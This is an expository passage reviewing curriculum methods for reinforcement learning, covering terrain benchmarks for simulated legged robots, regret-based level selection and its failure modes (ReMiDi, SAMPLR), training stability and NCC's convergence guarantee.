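The eight numbers that describe a level set the height and wavelength of bumps, the slope, the height and width of stairs, the width of gaps, and the height and size of blocks. A ninth quantity, the difficulty d, shrinks a level θ towards flat ground:

θ_d = θ_flat + d × (θ − θ_flat)

At d = 1 the level is unchanged, and at d = 0 it is flat. At d = 0.25, a level's 16° slope becomes 4° and its 4 cm gaps become 1 cm.

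The robot must follow a commanded speed and direction without seeing the terrain. It succeeds if it never falls and ends the episode at least a metre (scaled to its size) from its start. During training, the value network receives information about the nearby ground, so scores based on its predictions can distinguish between levels better than they could in JaxNav.

The two controls draw new random levels in every round and never score, store or replay them. Easy random sampling shrinks every level to d = 0.1. Mixed random sampling gives each level its own d, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. If a control does as well as a curation method, the difficulty of the training levels is enough to explain that method's success. ACCEL draws its new levels the same way as the easy control, so the difference in their performance shows what scoring, replay and editing add.

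Gilewicz and colleagues tested the students on random levels at d = 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and on a held-out suite of regular stairs, slopes, trenches, waves and blocks. Some held-out terrain is beyond the training range, such as uphill slopes of 20°, whereas the steepest in training is 18°. For each robot and test set, the top group contains the method with the highest mean and every method not significantly worse. Five robots and four test sets give 20 top groups.

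### Easy random levels on Go1

| Curriculum | Go1, random levels at d = 0.25 | Go1, held-out terrain | Places in top groups, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random sampling, full range | 34.9% | 30.2% | 0 |
| Easy random sampling | 61.6% | 38.6% | 4 |
| Mixed random sampling | 61.2% | 42.5% | 7 |
| Success-driven terrain curriculum | 62.3% | 45.8% | 13 |
| Robust PLR | 45.9% | 38.3% | 0 |
| Robust PLR scored by learnability | 45.1% | 40.5% | 5 |
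| ACCEL | 53.7% | 45.1% | 11 |
| ACCEL, edits that also enlarge features | 49.4% | 42.2% | 5 |
| The same, scored by learnability | 57.0% | 41.4% | 4 |
| ACCEL scored by learning progress | 64.0% | 40.4% | 7 |
| PAIRED | 28.9% | 37.3% | 1 |
| PAIRED with one-way cloning | 29.5% | 37.2% | 0 |
| PAIRED with two-way cloning | 24.6% | 21.1% | 7 |
| PAIRED's regret with ACCEL's buffer and edits | 33.3% | 40.7% | 5 |

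Selecting from full-range levels with robust PLR raised success on the d = 0.25 levels by 11 points over uniform sampling, while shrinking the levels without any selection raised it by 27 points. Random sampling of easy levels came within a point of the terrain curriculum. PAIRED's learned generator did worse than uniform sampling.

Even a Go1 that followed every command perfectly would travel far enough in only about 70% of episodes, because some commands make the robot turn. The best scores are close to this maximum, so the test can't separate the leading methods well.

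The d = 0.25 test also favours easy random sampling, whose training levels are closer to it in difficulty. But easy random sampling still beat uniform sampling at full difficulty, where the test levels came from exactly the distribution that uniform sampling trains on. Go1 students trained by uniform sampling solved 3.9% of these levels, compared with 13.2% for easy random sampling, 15.8% for mixed and 19.1% for the terrain curriculum. Uniform sampling seemed to benefit from training on the test distribution in Craftax, but this helps little when the robot fails almost every level it trains on.

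Easy random sampling improved results on the hardest levels as well as the average. On the worst quarter of the d = 0.25 levels on Go1, it solved 60.4%, compared with 27.4% for uniform sampling.

The size of the effect varied between robots. Easy random sampling raised success at d = 0.25 from 20.9% to 59.5% on Barkour, from 20.0% to 33.2% on Go2 and from 84.5% to 90.2% on W01-TEK, but made almost no difference on Spot. Gilewicz and colleagues had chosen the terrain ranges using W01-TEK, so that full-range levels would be neither trivial nor mostly unsolvable for that robot. The same ranges were too hard for the other robots. The best method solved 19% of full-range levels on Go1 and no more than 5% on Go2, Barkour and Spot.

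So uniform sampling did worst where its range did not suit the robot. The easy control also uses uniform sampling, but over a range one-tenth as wide, so the benchmark is better evidence against a badly chosen range than against random levels.

### A skill that hard levels did not teach

Another set of tests varied one terrain feature at a time, and its results help explain the ranking. Uniformly trained Go1 robots handled 3 cm steps up, 12° uphill slopes and 10 cm bumps, all well above anything in a d = 0.25 level. But they failed even the narrowest gaps tested, which were 1 cm wide, and d = 0.25 levels have gaps of up to 1.5 cm. Robots trained on easy random levels managed gaps of about 2.1 cm, although their training gaps were never wider than 0.6 cm.

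On Barkour, the six curricula whose robots could cross at least some gaps solved 51–60% of the d = 0.25 levels, while the other eight solved 21–36%. Much of the easy control's advantage on these two robots may come from the single skill of crossing gaps, which a student can learn when the gaps are tiny and the rest of the terrain is mild.

This skill may depend on how the simulator represents terrain. The simulator stores heights at points about 5 cm apart, so a 1 cm gap probably appears as scattered pits rather than a continuous trench. Crossing it in simulation may not be much like crossing a narrow trench with a real robot.

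### What curation adds on held-out terrain

The trenches in the held-out suite are at least 5 cm wide, wider than any gap that Go1 or Barkour crossed, so the ability to cross narrower ones probably does little to improve scores there. Easy random sampling was never in the top group on held-out terrain. On Go1 it trailed the terrain curriculum by 7 points, although the two were nearly equal on random levels.

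| Robot | Easy random, d = 0.25 | ACCEL, d = 0.25 | Easy random, held-out | ACCEL, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W01-TEK | 90.2% | 90.5% | 55.4% | 57.5% |
| Go1 | 61.6% | 53.7% | 38.6% | 45.1% |
| Go2 | 33.2% | 27.8% | 23.8% | 33.4% |
| Barkour | 59.5% | 54.7% | 28.3% | 38.3% |
| Spot | 14.1% | 17.4% | 8.0% | 17.1% |

ACCEL did 2 to 10 points better on held-out terrain with all five robots, even though it used about a fifth of its steps only to score levels. Starting from easy levels was therefore enough for good results on mild random terrain, but selecting and editing those levels made the robots better at terrain with a different structure.

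The choice of score also mattered. When ACCEL scored levels by learning progress, the rise in the student's return since its last visit to a level, it did about as well as easy random sampling on both kinds of test. This may be because an edited level scores 0 on its first visit, however hard it is, so harder edited levels have no early advantage.

PAIRED beat uniform sampling on the held-out terrain of Go1, Barkour and Spot, but ACCEL beat PAIRED there on every robot. Two of the usual explanations for PAIRED's failures do not fit this case well, because its generator had an entropy bonus meant to keep levels varied, and it chose all eight numbers at once instead of making dozens of placements for a single reward.

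PAIRED's regret estimate seems to have been part of the problem. When the researchers replaced PAIRED's generator with ACCEL's buffer and edits but kept its two-student score, success on Go1's d = 0.25 levels was 33.3%, 20 percentage points below ordinary ACCEL, which started from the same easy levels.

### A curriculum with neither regret nor an adversary

Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) introduced the terrain curriculum in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained thousands of simulated robots at once, giving each a terrain type and a difficulty level. A robot moved up a level if it walked off the edge of its 8-metre tile, and down a level if it covered less than half the distance required by its commanded speed. Robots that completed the top level restarted at a random level, which kept the terrain varied and helped prevent forgetting.

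Gilewicz and colleagues adapted this rule to groups of 32 robots:

1. Each of 256 groups receives one random full-range level, which it keeps for the whole run, and a starting row between 0 and 5. In row r, the group trains on its level at d = r/10.
2. If at least half of the group succeeds, it moves up a row.
3. If fewer succeed and the robots cover less than half of their commanded distance on average, the group moves down a row. Otherwise it stays where it is.
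4. A group that passes row 10 moves to a random row.

This gives the student at most about 2,560 different terrains, plus flat ground. Uniform sampling gave the Go1 student over 100,000. The smaller set worked better because its difficulty followed the student's ability.

The terrain curriculum can separate hard levels from impossible ones without computing regret. If a terrain is impossible at full difficulty, the group of robots fails and moves to easier versions until it reaches one the robots can learn from. Groups tend to stay near the difficulty at which about half of the robots succeed, which is also where learnability peaks. The algorithm doesn't have to score or store any levels to do this.

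Rudin and colleagues point out that, with thousands of robots, their positions on the terrain already show how well the policy performs at each difficulty, so a generator network does not have to learn this. But the method needs a designer who knows how to make any level easier. On walking terrain, the designer can shrink slopes and steps, but a maze has no equally dependable setting. The method also gives every group the same share of training, so it does not concentrate on the terrains with the highest regret, and it has no minimax-regret guarantee.

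An adaptive method can also work without an ordered scale of difficulty. Li, Li and Hutter (2026), in *Scaling Rough Terrain Locomotion with Automatic Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, trained the four-legged robot ANYmal D on a fixed set of tasks, such as ranges of speed and types of terrain. For each task they measured learning progress (LP), the change in average reward between consecutive evaluations, and set

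probability of a task ∝ exp(LP / β)

where a smaller β concentrates training on the tasks with the most progress. Tasks that the robot always fails and tasks it has mastered both have little progress. On flat ground, training moved from slow to fast walking without being told which was easier, then returned to slower speeds when progress on the fastest ones stopped. The method tracked commanded speeds better overall than uniform sampling or PLR. Li and colleagues did not include a control that sampled mostly easy tasks at random, so their comparison can't separate the benefit of adapting from that of easier training.

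### Spot reverses the ranking

On Spot, PAIRED with two-way cloning had the highest mean on all four test sets. It solved 23.2% of held-out levels, and a method combining PAIRED's regret with ACCEL's buffer and edits solved 21.0%. ACCEL solved 17.1%, the terrain curriculum 11.9% and easy random sampling 8.0%. At d = 0.25, all fourteen methods scored between 14.1% and 17.9%, probably because none of them taught Spot to cross gaps. PAIRED with two-way cloning did better on other features, such as uphill slopes, where it could climb about 5° while most methods failed at 3°.

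This is a success for a learned generator, but on Go2 the same method solved only 0.2% of d = 0.25 levels, and the robot could hardly walk even on flat ground. Someone with a new robot could not have predicted which result they would get. The ranking of methods at d = 0.25 was similar on the other four robots but unrelated or roughly opposite on Spot, and it is unclear why.

### How strong the evidence is

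The top-group counts are only a rough guide. Comparing thirteen methods with the leader in 20 test sets takes 260 significance tests, and Gilewicz and colleagues did not correct for multiple testing. Even if all methods were equally good, 13 or more of these comparisons would find a method significantly worse than the leader by chance. The 20 results are also not independent, because the same trained robots appear in all four test sets.

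A method can also enter a top group because its results vary widely, which makes a significant difference hard to detect. This happened on W01-TEK at d = 0.25, where PAIRED with two-way cloning qualified with an average of 70.3% and a standard deviation of 26 points, while easy random sampling averaged 90.2% with little variation and did not qualify. Three of the cloning method's seven top-group places came from W01-TEK. The large differences on Go1 and Barkour are much more reliable, since they are many times the variation between runs.

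Those differences may depend on the training budget. Success on Go1 and Barkour was still rising after a billion steps, so uniform sampling might have partly caught up with more training. On W01-TEK, where most methods levelled off within about 100 million steps, easy random sampling led uniform sampling by only 6 points, although this robot's terrain range was also more suitable.

Some of the methods were adaptations, such as the version of SFL, which kept old levels in PLR's buffer. Its weak results on random levels are therefore little evidence about SFL as Rutherford and colleagues designed it. PAIRED and its variants had twice as much simulation as the other methods, so a lack of experience does not explain their poor results on four robots. The extra simulation might have contributed to their lead on Spot, because cloning lets one student learn from the other's experience.

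### Controls that match difficulty exactly

The two random controls train on a different mix of difficulties from the terrain curriculum, so a difference in their results could come from the mix or from the order. Shin and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Curriculum Learning as Transport*, separated these effects in supervised learning. They trained transformer networks on 12 synthetic tasks with graded difficulty. Their control spent the same total share of training on each difficulty level as the curriculum but drew the levels in random order. Easy-to-hard training did better than this control on the hardest examples, even when the two performed similarly on average. It also beat hard-to-easy training on the hardest level in 92 of 99 conditions.

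These networks learned from fixed examples, whereas a robot's own behaviour determines what data it collects, so order could matter more or less in reinforcement learning. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to logic problems and found that easy-to-hard order favoured hard problems and hard-to-easy order favoured easy ones, but mixing the problems uniformly did better overall than either.

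*Reinforcement Learning in Super Mario Bros* (2026) found that order had a larger effect. Its agents trained on maps made of the same six segments of the game's first level. They won 94.7% of games with the segments in their original order, 89.0% on average in random orders and 48.5% in reverse. Here the order also determines what an agent can practise, since one that keeps dying in a hard first segment never reaches the easier ones.

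## When a regret-driven curriculum does harm

Poor results with regret-based training often come from inaccurate estimates of regret or from generators that explore too little. But even an adversary that has exact regret values for every level can do harm if the student can't observe everything that matters. The adversary may spend most of training on levels where the student has nothing left to learn, or teach the student the wrong odds for a random event. Uniform random sampling avoids the first of these problems, and also the second if the sampler uses the right odds.

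### Regret that no policy can remove

Beukman and colleagues illustrate the first problem with T-mazes, where the agent has to turn left or right without seeing which side the goal is on. The correct turn earns 1 and the wrong one −1. Each maze has a policy that always earns 1, but no single policy can do so in both because the mazes look the same. A student that turns left with probability x has a regret of 2(1 − x) if the goal is on the left and 2x if it is on the right. Its worst-case regret is lowest at x = 0.5, where the regret is 1 in both mazes.

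Suppose the level space also contains ordinary mazes, where success earns at most 0.9 and failure earns 0, so regret can't exceed 0.9. Once the student guesses at random in the T-mazes, a regret-maximising adversary will always pick T-mazes, and the student will never practise on ordinary ones. This student still satisfies minimax regret, because its largest regret is 1 and no policy can make that maximum smaller. If half of the random levels are T-mazes, uniform sampling wastes half of training on them but uses the other half on mazes the student can learn to solve.

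*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* splits the expected regret on a mix of levels into two parts. The first is the student's shortfall from the best single policy for that mix. The second is irreducible regret, which remains even under that best policy. In an even mix of the two T-mazes, a student that guesses has a shortfall of 0 and an irreducible regret of 1. Training can reduce only the shortfall, but the adversary maximises the sum of the two parts.

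Beukman and colleagues call the resulting halt in learning regret stagnation. It cannot happen if one policy is optimal on every level, and some guarantees depend on such a policy existing. For example, *SPADE* (2026) trains a reasoning agent against an environment designer. It proves that no regret remains in any environment at a pure Nash equilibrium, under assumptions that ensure one policy is optimal in every environment.

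### Refining the objective

To avoid stagnation, Beukman and colleagues propose a stricter objective, Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret. It solves a series of games:

1. The student and adversary play the ordinary minimax-regret game to equilibrium.
2. The student's behaviour becomes fixed in every situation that can arise on the levels the adversary chose. A situation means the full history of what the student has observed and done.
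3. The two play again on the remaining levels, and the student can change its behaviour only in new situations.
4. This repeats until no levels remain.

In the example, the first game sets how the student guesses in T-mazes, and later games train it on ordinary mazes. Beukman and colleagues prove that the final policy still satisfies minimax regret. Each new game also leaves the student's regret on earlier levels unchanged and never raises its largest regret on the remaining levels.

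The simpler approach of minimizing worst-case regret from every situation onwards can lead to much higher regret over the full game. Suppose a student must bet $100 on whether it is in level A or level B, after seeing a signal that is right 99% of the time. Following the signal earns $98 on average in either level, so the regret is $2. But if regret is minimized only from the point after the signal, the calculation ignores how likely each level is, and the safest choice is to bet at random. A student that does this earns nothing on average, so its regret in the full game is $100.

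The practical algorithm, ReMiDi, approximates the series of games with several buffers. It runs robust PLR on one buffer for a fixed time and then starts another. Before a new random level can enter the later buffer, ReMiDi replays the student's actions from that level on the levels in earlier buffers. If an earlier level produces the same observations throughout, ReMiDi rejects the new level. If the observations match only at first, the student trains only on the part where they differ. In the maze experiments, ReMiDi used four buffers of 256 levels each.

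### ReMiDi against robust PLR

Beukman and colleagues gave robust PLR and ReMiDi the exact regret in the maze and lever experiments and ran each ten times. When half of the randomly generated levels were T-mazes, robust PLR trained almost entirely on those and did poorly on hand-made mazes. ReMiDi moved on to ordinary mazes and did better. In another experiment, half of the random mazes blindfolded the agent by setting its observations to zero. Robust PLR trained almost entirely on these but still solved many test mazes, so getting stuck was less harmful there.

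The clearest failure came in a game with 64 levers, only one of them correct. On some levels the student can see which lever is correct, and it earns 1 for pulling that lever and −1 for pulling any other. On the rest the answer is hidden, and the rewards are 10 and −10. Guessing on a hidden level earns about −9.7 on average, a regret of 19.7, while regret on a visible level can't exceed 2. Robust PLR favors high-regret levels, so it hardly trained on the visible ones and failed at this easy task. ReMiDi learned to pull the correct lever whenever it was visible. On hidden levels, both methods chose correctly about one time in 64.

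In some levels of a robotics experiment, a simulated robot had to walk while a disturbance altered its actions. In others, it had to guess a hidden action for a reward of 10,000 or −10,000. The table shows the mean return for walking without disturbances.

| Method | Ant | Half-Cheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust PLR | −50 | −19 | 67 | 126 |
| Robust PLR scored by lowest return | −49 | −16 | 86 | 148 |
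| ReMiDi | 257 | 321 | 193 | 344 |

Beukman and colleagues designed these levels to have high irreducible regret, which they acknowledge has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. Their experiments show that regret-based selection can fail, but they did not test uniform sampling, so the results don't show how much better it would do.

Random curation has the same problem, since the method that failed was robust PLR. Beukman and colleagues suggest that inexact regret estimates make stagnation less severe, but this depends on the score. Suppose the student guesses in a T-maze, has succeeded there at least once, and correctly predicts an average return of 0. MaxMC then gives the maze a score of 1, which equals its true regret. Learnability is no better here, because it stays at its maximum while the student guesses.

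ReMiDi requires knowing which levels the student can tell apart. The researchers could compute this exactly in their environments, but elsewhere an algorithm might have to learn it. *Improving Environment Novelty Quantification for Effective Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) instead proposes selecting levels for novelty as well as regret, so that training also includes levels without the highest regret.

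### Learning the wrong odds

A curriculum can also harm a student by changing how often a hidden random event occurs. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this with a choice between an apple and a banana. Only one is correct on each level, and the student can't see which. A correct apple earns 3, a correct banana earns 10, and a wrong choice earns nothing. If the apple is correct 70% of the time, the banana is the better choice, because always choosing it earns 0.3 × 10 = 3 on average, while always choosing the apple earns 0.7 × 3 = 2.1.

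A student that always chooses the banana has a regret of 3 on apple levels and 0 on banana levels, so a regret-maximising adversary gives it apple levels. Once apple levels exceed 10/13 (about 77%) of training, the apple becomes the better choice. If the student switches to the apple, its regret on banana levels is 10, and the adversary switches to banana levels. The only stable outcome is for the student to choose the apple 3/13 of the time. Under the true odds, this earns about 2.79, less than the 3 from always choosing the banana, because minimax regret protects the student against odds that the designer knows to be wrong.

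This problem arises only when the student can't work out the hidden fact before it has to act. Let τ be everything the student has observed and done so far. The expected return of a policy π from that point is

V(π | τ) = Σ_θ P(θ | τ) × V(π | τ, θ), where P(θ | τ) ∝ P(θ) × P(τ | θ)

A curriculum changes P(θ), the frequency of each level. If τ reveals the level, the sum has only one term, so the change has no effect. If several levels are still possible, the change can alter which action looks best.

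In the experiment, the student first had to cross up to eight rooms, kicking down locked doors on the way. Each method was run ten times. After 200 million steps, uniform sampling had levelled off at a mean return of about 1, and robust PLR did worst. Uniform sampling used the correct odds, but its students struggled to reach the fruit. Robust PLR kept changing how often the apple was correct, which made it hard for the student to settle on a choice.

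A simple correction called naive grounding solved both problems. The curriculum still determined the rooms, but the algorithm picked which fruit was correct using the true probabilities. Students trained this way crossed more rooms and learned to choose the banana.

### Driving on black ice

Naive grounding is less suitable when rare events call for practice. On a road with invisible ice, a driver has to learn how to handle a slippery stretch but should not expect ice everywhere. If the curriculum uses the true odds throughout, the student rarely gets this practice. Jiang and colleagues therefore developed Sample-Matched PLR (SAMPLR), which allows the curriculum to choose icy tracks but corrects what the student learns from them:

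1. Robust PLR picks a track from its buffer, and the student drives on it.
2. At each step, the algorithm uses the true odds and the track so far to calculate how likely ice is on the remaining tiles.
3. A second simulator copies the car's exact position and motion, then redraws the remaining ice at those odds.
4. The student learns from the reward and next state that its action produces in the second simulator.

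Selection therefore affects which situations the student experiences, but not what it learns to expect next. In the experiment, the chance of ice on each tile varied between tracks and averaged 1 in 16. Suppose the student has driven over ten tiles, four of them icy. The estimated chance of ice on the next tile rises to (1 + 4)/(16 + 10), or about 19%. The algorithm uses this estimate even if half of the remaining tiles on the buffered track are icy.

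Ten students per method trained for 5 million steps and then drove on the Formula One circuits. The table shows their mean returns.

| Chance of ice per tile | Uniform sampling | Robust PLR | Robust PLR, naive grounding | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in deployment | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |
| 80% | −131 | −151 | −139 | −111 |

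At realistic ice rates, robust PLR trails uniform sampling by little more than one standard error. Its 75-point gap to naive grounding is stronger evidence of harm, because the two methods differ only in the odds of ice. SAMPLR matches naive grounding at realistic rates, and its advantage over all the other methods is significant at ice rates of 40% and above.

Robust PLR did poorly because it trained the student on less ice than uniform sampling did. This was unexpected, since the more obvious danger was that it would select too much ice and produce a timid driver. Jiang and colleagues suggest that regret was higher on ice-free tracks because good drivers can earn much more reward there. A designer may therefore not know in advance whether a curriculum will make a condition such as ice more or less common in training.

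Random curation has this problem too, because robust PLR was the method that went wrong. Uniform sampling avoids it only if the designer knows the true odds and samples from them. SAMPLR also needs those odds, or an estimate of them, and a simulator that can return to any state. The experiment used the exact chance of ice and a perfect copy of the simulator, so it doesn't show how much errors in a learned model would matter.

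SAMPLR has a guarantee like the one for minimax regret. At equilibrium, if the student performs within ε of the best policy on the highest-regret levels, it also does so in the situations it meets on any other level, when outcomes follow their true probabilities. This guarantee assumes that every possible level has some chance of appearing in the curriculum. Beukman and colleagues point out that regret stagnation can break this assumption, because the adversary may choose only levels with irreducible regret.

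### When the student stops learning

Under an adaptive curriculum, the student's performance determines which levels it gets next, and those levels change the student. This loop can go wrong. When Mediratta and colleagues trained PAIRED on car racing, for example, the protagonist never caught up. Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2026), in *Training Stability Under Adaptive Curricula*, investigated whether random curation has similar problems. They used PPO to train students on Kinetix's random physics problems, with five runs of 2 billion steps in most experiments.

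After 2 billion steps, PLR had a higher return on random levels than uniform sampling, but its networks showed worrying signs. They had larger gradients, represented different states more similarly, and were worse at ranking good and bad outcomes by predicted return. PLR's predictions got worse most on the largest levels, where its networks' weights also grew most.

PLR and ACCEL both use predictions to score levels, so poor predictions could start a harmful cycle in which bad scores lead to bad levels and the student learns even less. On the largest levels, positive value loss stayed high while learnability and success were low. Obando-Ceron and colleagues interpret this as PLR continuing to prioritise levels that the student can't learn from. However, their settings list MaxMC as PLR's score, so a high positive value loss does not prove that PLR was prioritising those levels.

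The researchers then tried to stabilise the student without changing how the curriculum chose levels. The best combination limited the size of the value network's weights and had the network predict probabilities for 51 ranges of return instead of a single number. This combination raised returns with PLR at all three level sizes. Limiting the weights accounted for most of the gain on the largest levels. In a longer run on small levels, the ordinary student's return fell after 2 billion steps, while the stabilised student kept improving up to 5 billion.

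The changes also helped with SFL and ACCEL, which means random curation suffers from unstable training. But they helped with uniform sampling too, so regret-driven selection can't be the only cause of the instability. PPO changes the student's behaviour, and therefore its data, even when the level distribution is fixed. The researchers don't claim that adaptive selection caused the deterioration, and PLR's higher return suggests that selection was still worthwhile in this case.

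PPO itself may be part of the cause. *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments* (Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues, 2026) argues that a student can stop improving because each round of updates changes its policy too much relative to the noise in the data. In a robot-control task, students that had stopped improving began to learn again as soon as the researchers kept the policy closer to its earlier versions. With more than a million parallel environments, performance in Kinetix kept rising for a trillion steps, whereas it levelled off within 10 billion under standard settings. A plateau therefore doesn't prove that the curriculum has run out of useful levels.

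Obando-Ceron and colleagues found a more limited benefit from parallel environments over 2 billion steps. PLR improved as the number of environments rose to 2,048, but increasing it to 4,096 added little. Stabilising the student helped with both 128 and 2,048 environments, so it may take less compute than adding environments when simulation is slow.

### A curriculum that provably converges

Monette and colleagues designed NCC to have the convergence proof that robust PLR lacks. NCC gives each level θ_i in a fixed set a probability y_i and looks for

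min over π, max over y of [ Σ_i y_i × regret(π, θ_i) + α × H(y) ]

where H(y) = −Σ_i y_i ln y_i is the entropy of the probabilities. Without this term, the adversary would put all its weight on the level with the highest regret and could jump to another after a tiny change in the student. With it, the best probabilities are proportional to exp(regret/α), apart from a small minimum for each level. If α is 0.032, a value used in the maze experiments, two levels with regrets of 0.50 and 0.51 get about 42% and 58% of the weight. The adversary therefore adjusts gradually as the student learns.

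NCC also updates the adversary much faster than the student, so that the adversary can keep up. Monette and colleagues prove that, in a finite number of steps, the algorithm finds a policy where the student's objective, against the adversary's best response, is almost flat. Formally, the gradient is smaller than any chosen ε. The proof has several conditions:

- The set of levels is finite and fixed, episodes have a maximum length, and rewards are bounded.
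- The score is regret or negative return, so that the adversary gains exactly what the student loses.
- The policy changes smoothly with the network's weights and gives every action some minimum probability.
- The student learns by simple gradient steps instead of PPO.

This is a weaker result than reaching minimax regret. The policy may occur at any point in training, not necessarily at the end, and may be far from the best one. For example, a student that almost never reaches the goal can have a nearly flat objective because no small change in its behaviour would help.

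Even a perfect solution could differ from minimax regret because of the entropy term, which can add up to α ln N to the objective when there are N levels. For α = 0.032 and 4,000 levels, the student's largest regret could therefore be up to about 0.27 above the smallest possible, ignoring the minimum probabilities. This bound is loose. A smaller α would tighten it but make the adversary less stable.

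Convergence doesn't solve the problem of irreducible regret either. Suppose half of the levels are T-mazes with a regret of 1 and half are ordinary mazes with a regret of 0.9. At the same α, the ordinary mazes get about 4% of the weight. If the student improves and its regret on them drops to 0.8, their share falls to about 0.2%. The entropy term keeps their share above zero, but the share shrinks as the student improves.

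The practical version of NCC departs from the proof's conditions because they made it perform worse. It uses PPO, usually replaces low-scoring levels with new random ones, and can score levels in other ways. On XLand-Minigrid, it solved considerably more tasks than earlier methods, but only when it scored levels by learnability, which the proof does not cover. The listed settings for that experiment also have α at 0, which removes the entropy term. In Craftax, NCC with generalised learnability beat PLR but did about as well as SFL with the same scoring function.

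NCC is a form of random curation, because a random sampler supplies its levels and it learns only how often to use each one. The proof does not extend to PAIRED, whose adversary is a neural network that generates levels. When the adversary only sets the probabilities of a fixed list of levels, an entropy term gives it a single best response to each student, but a generator's weights affect its levels in a much more complicated way.
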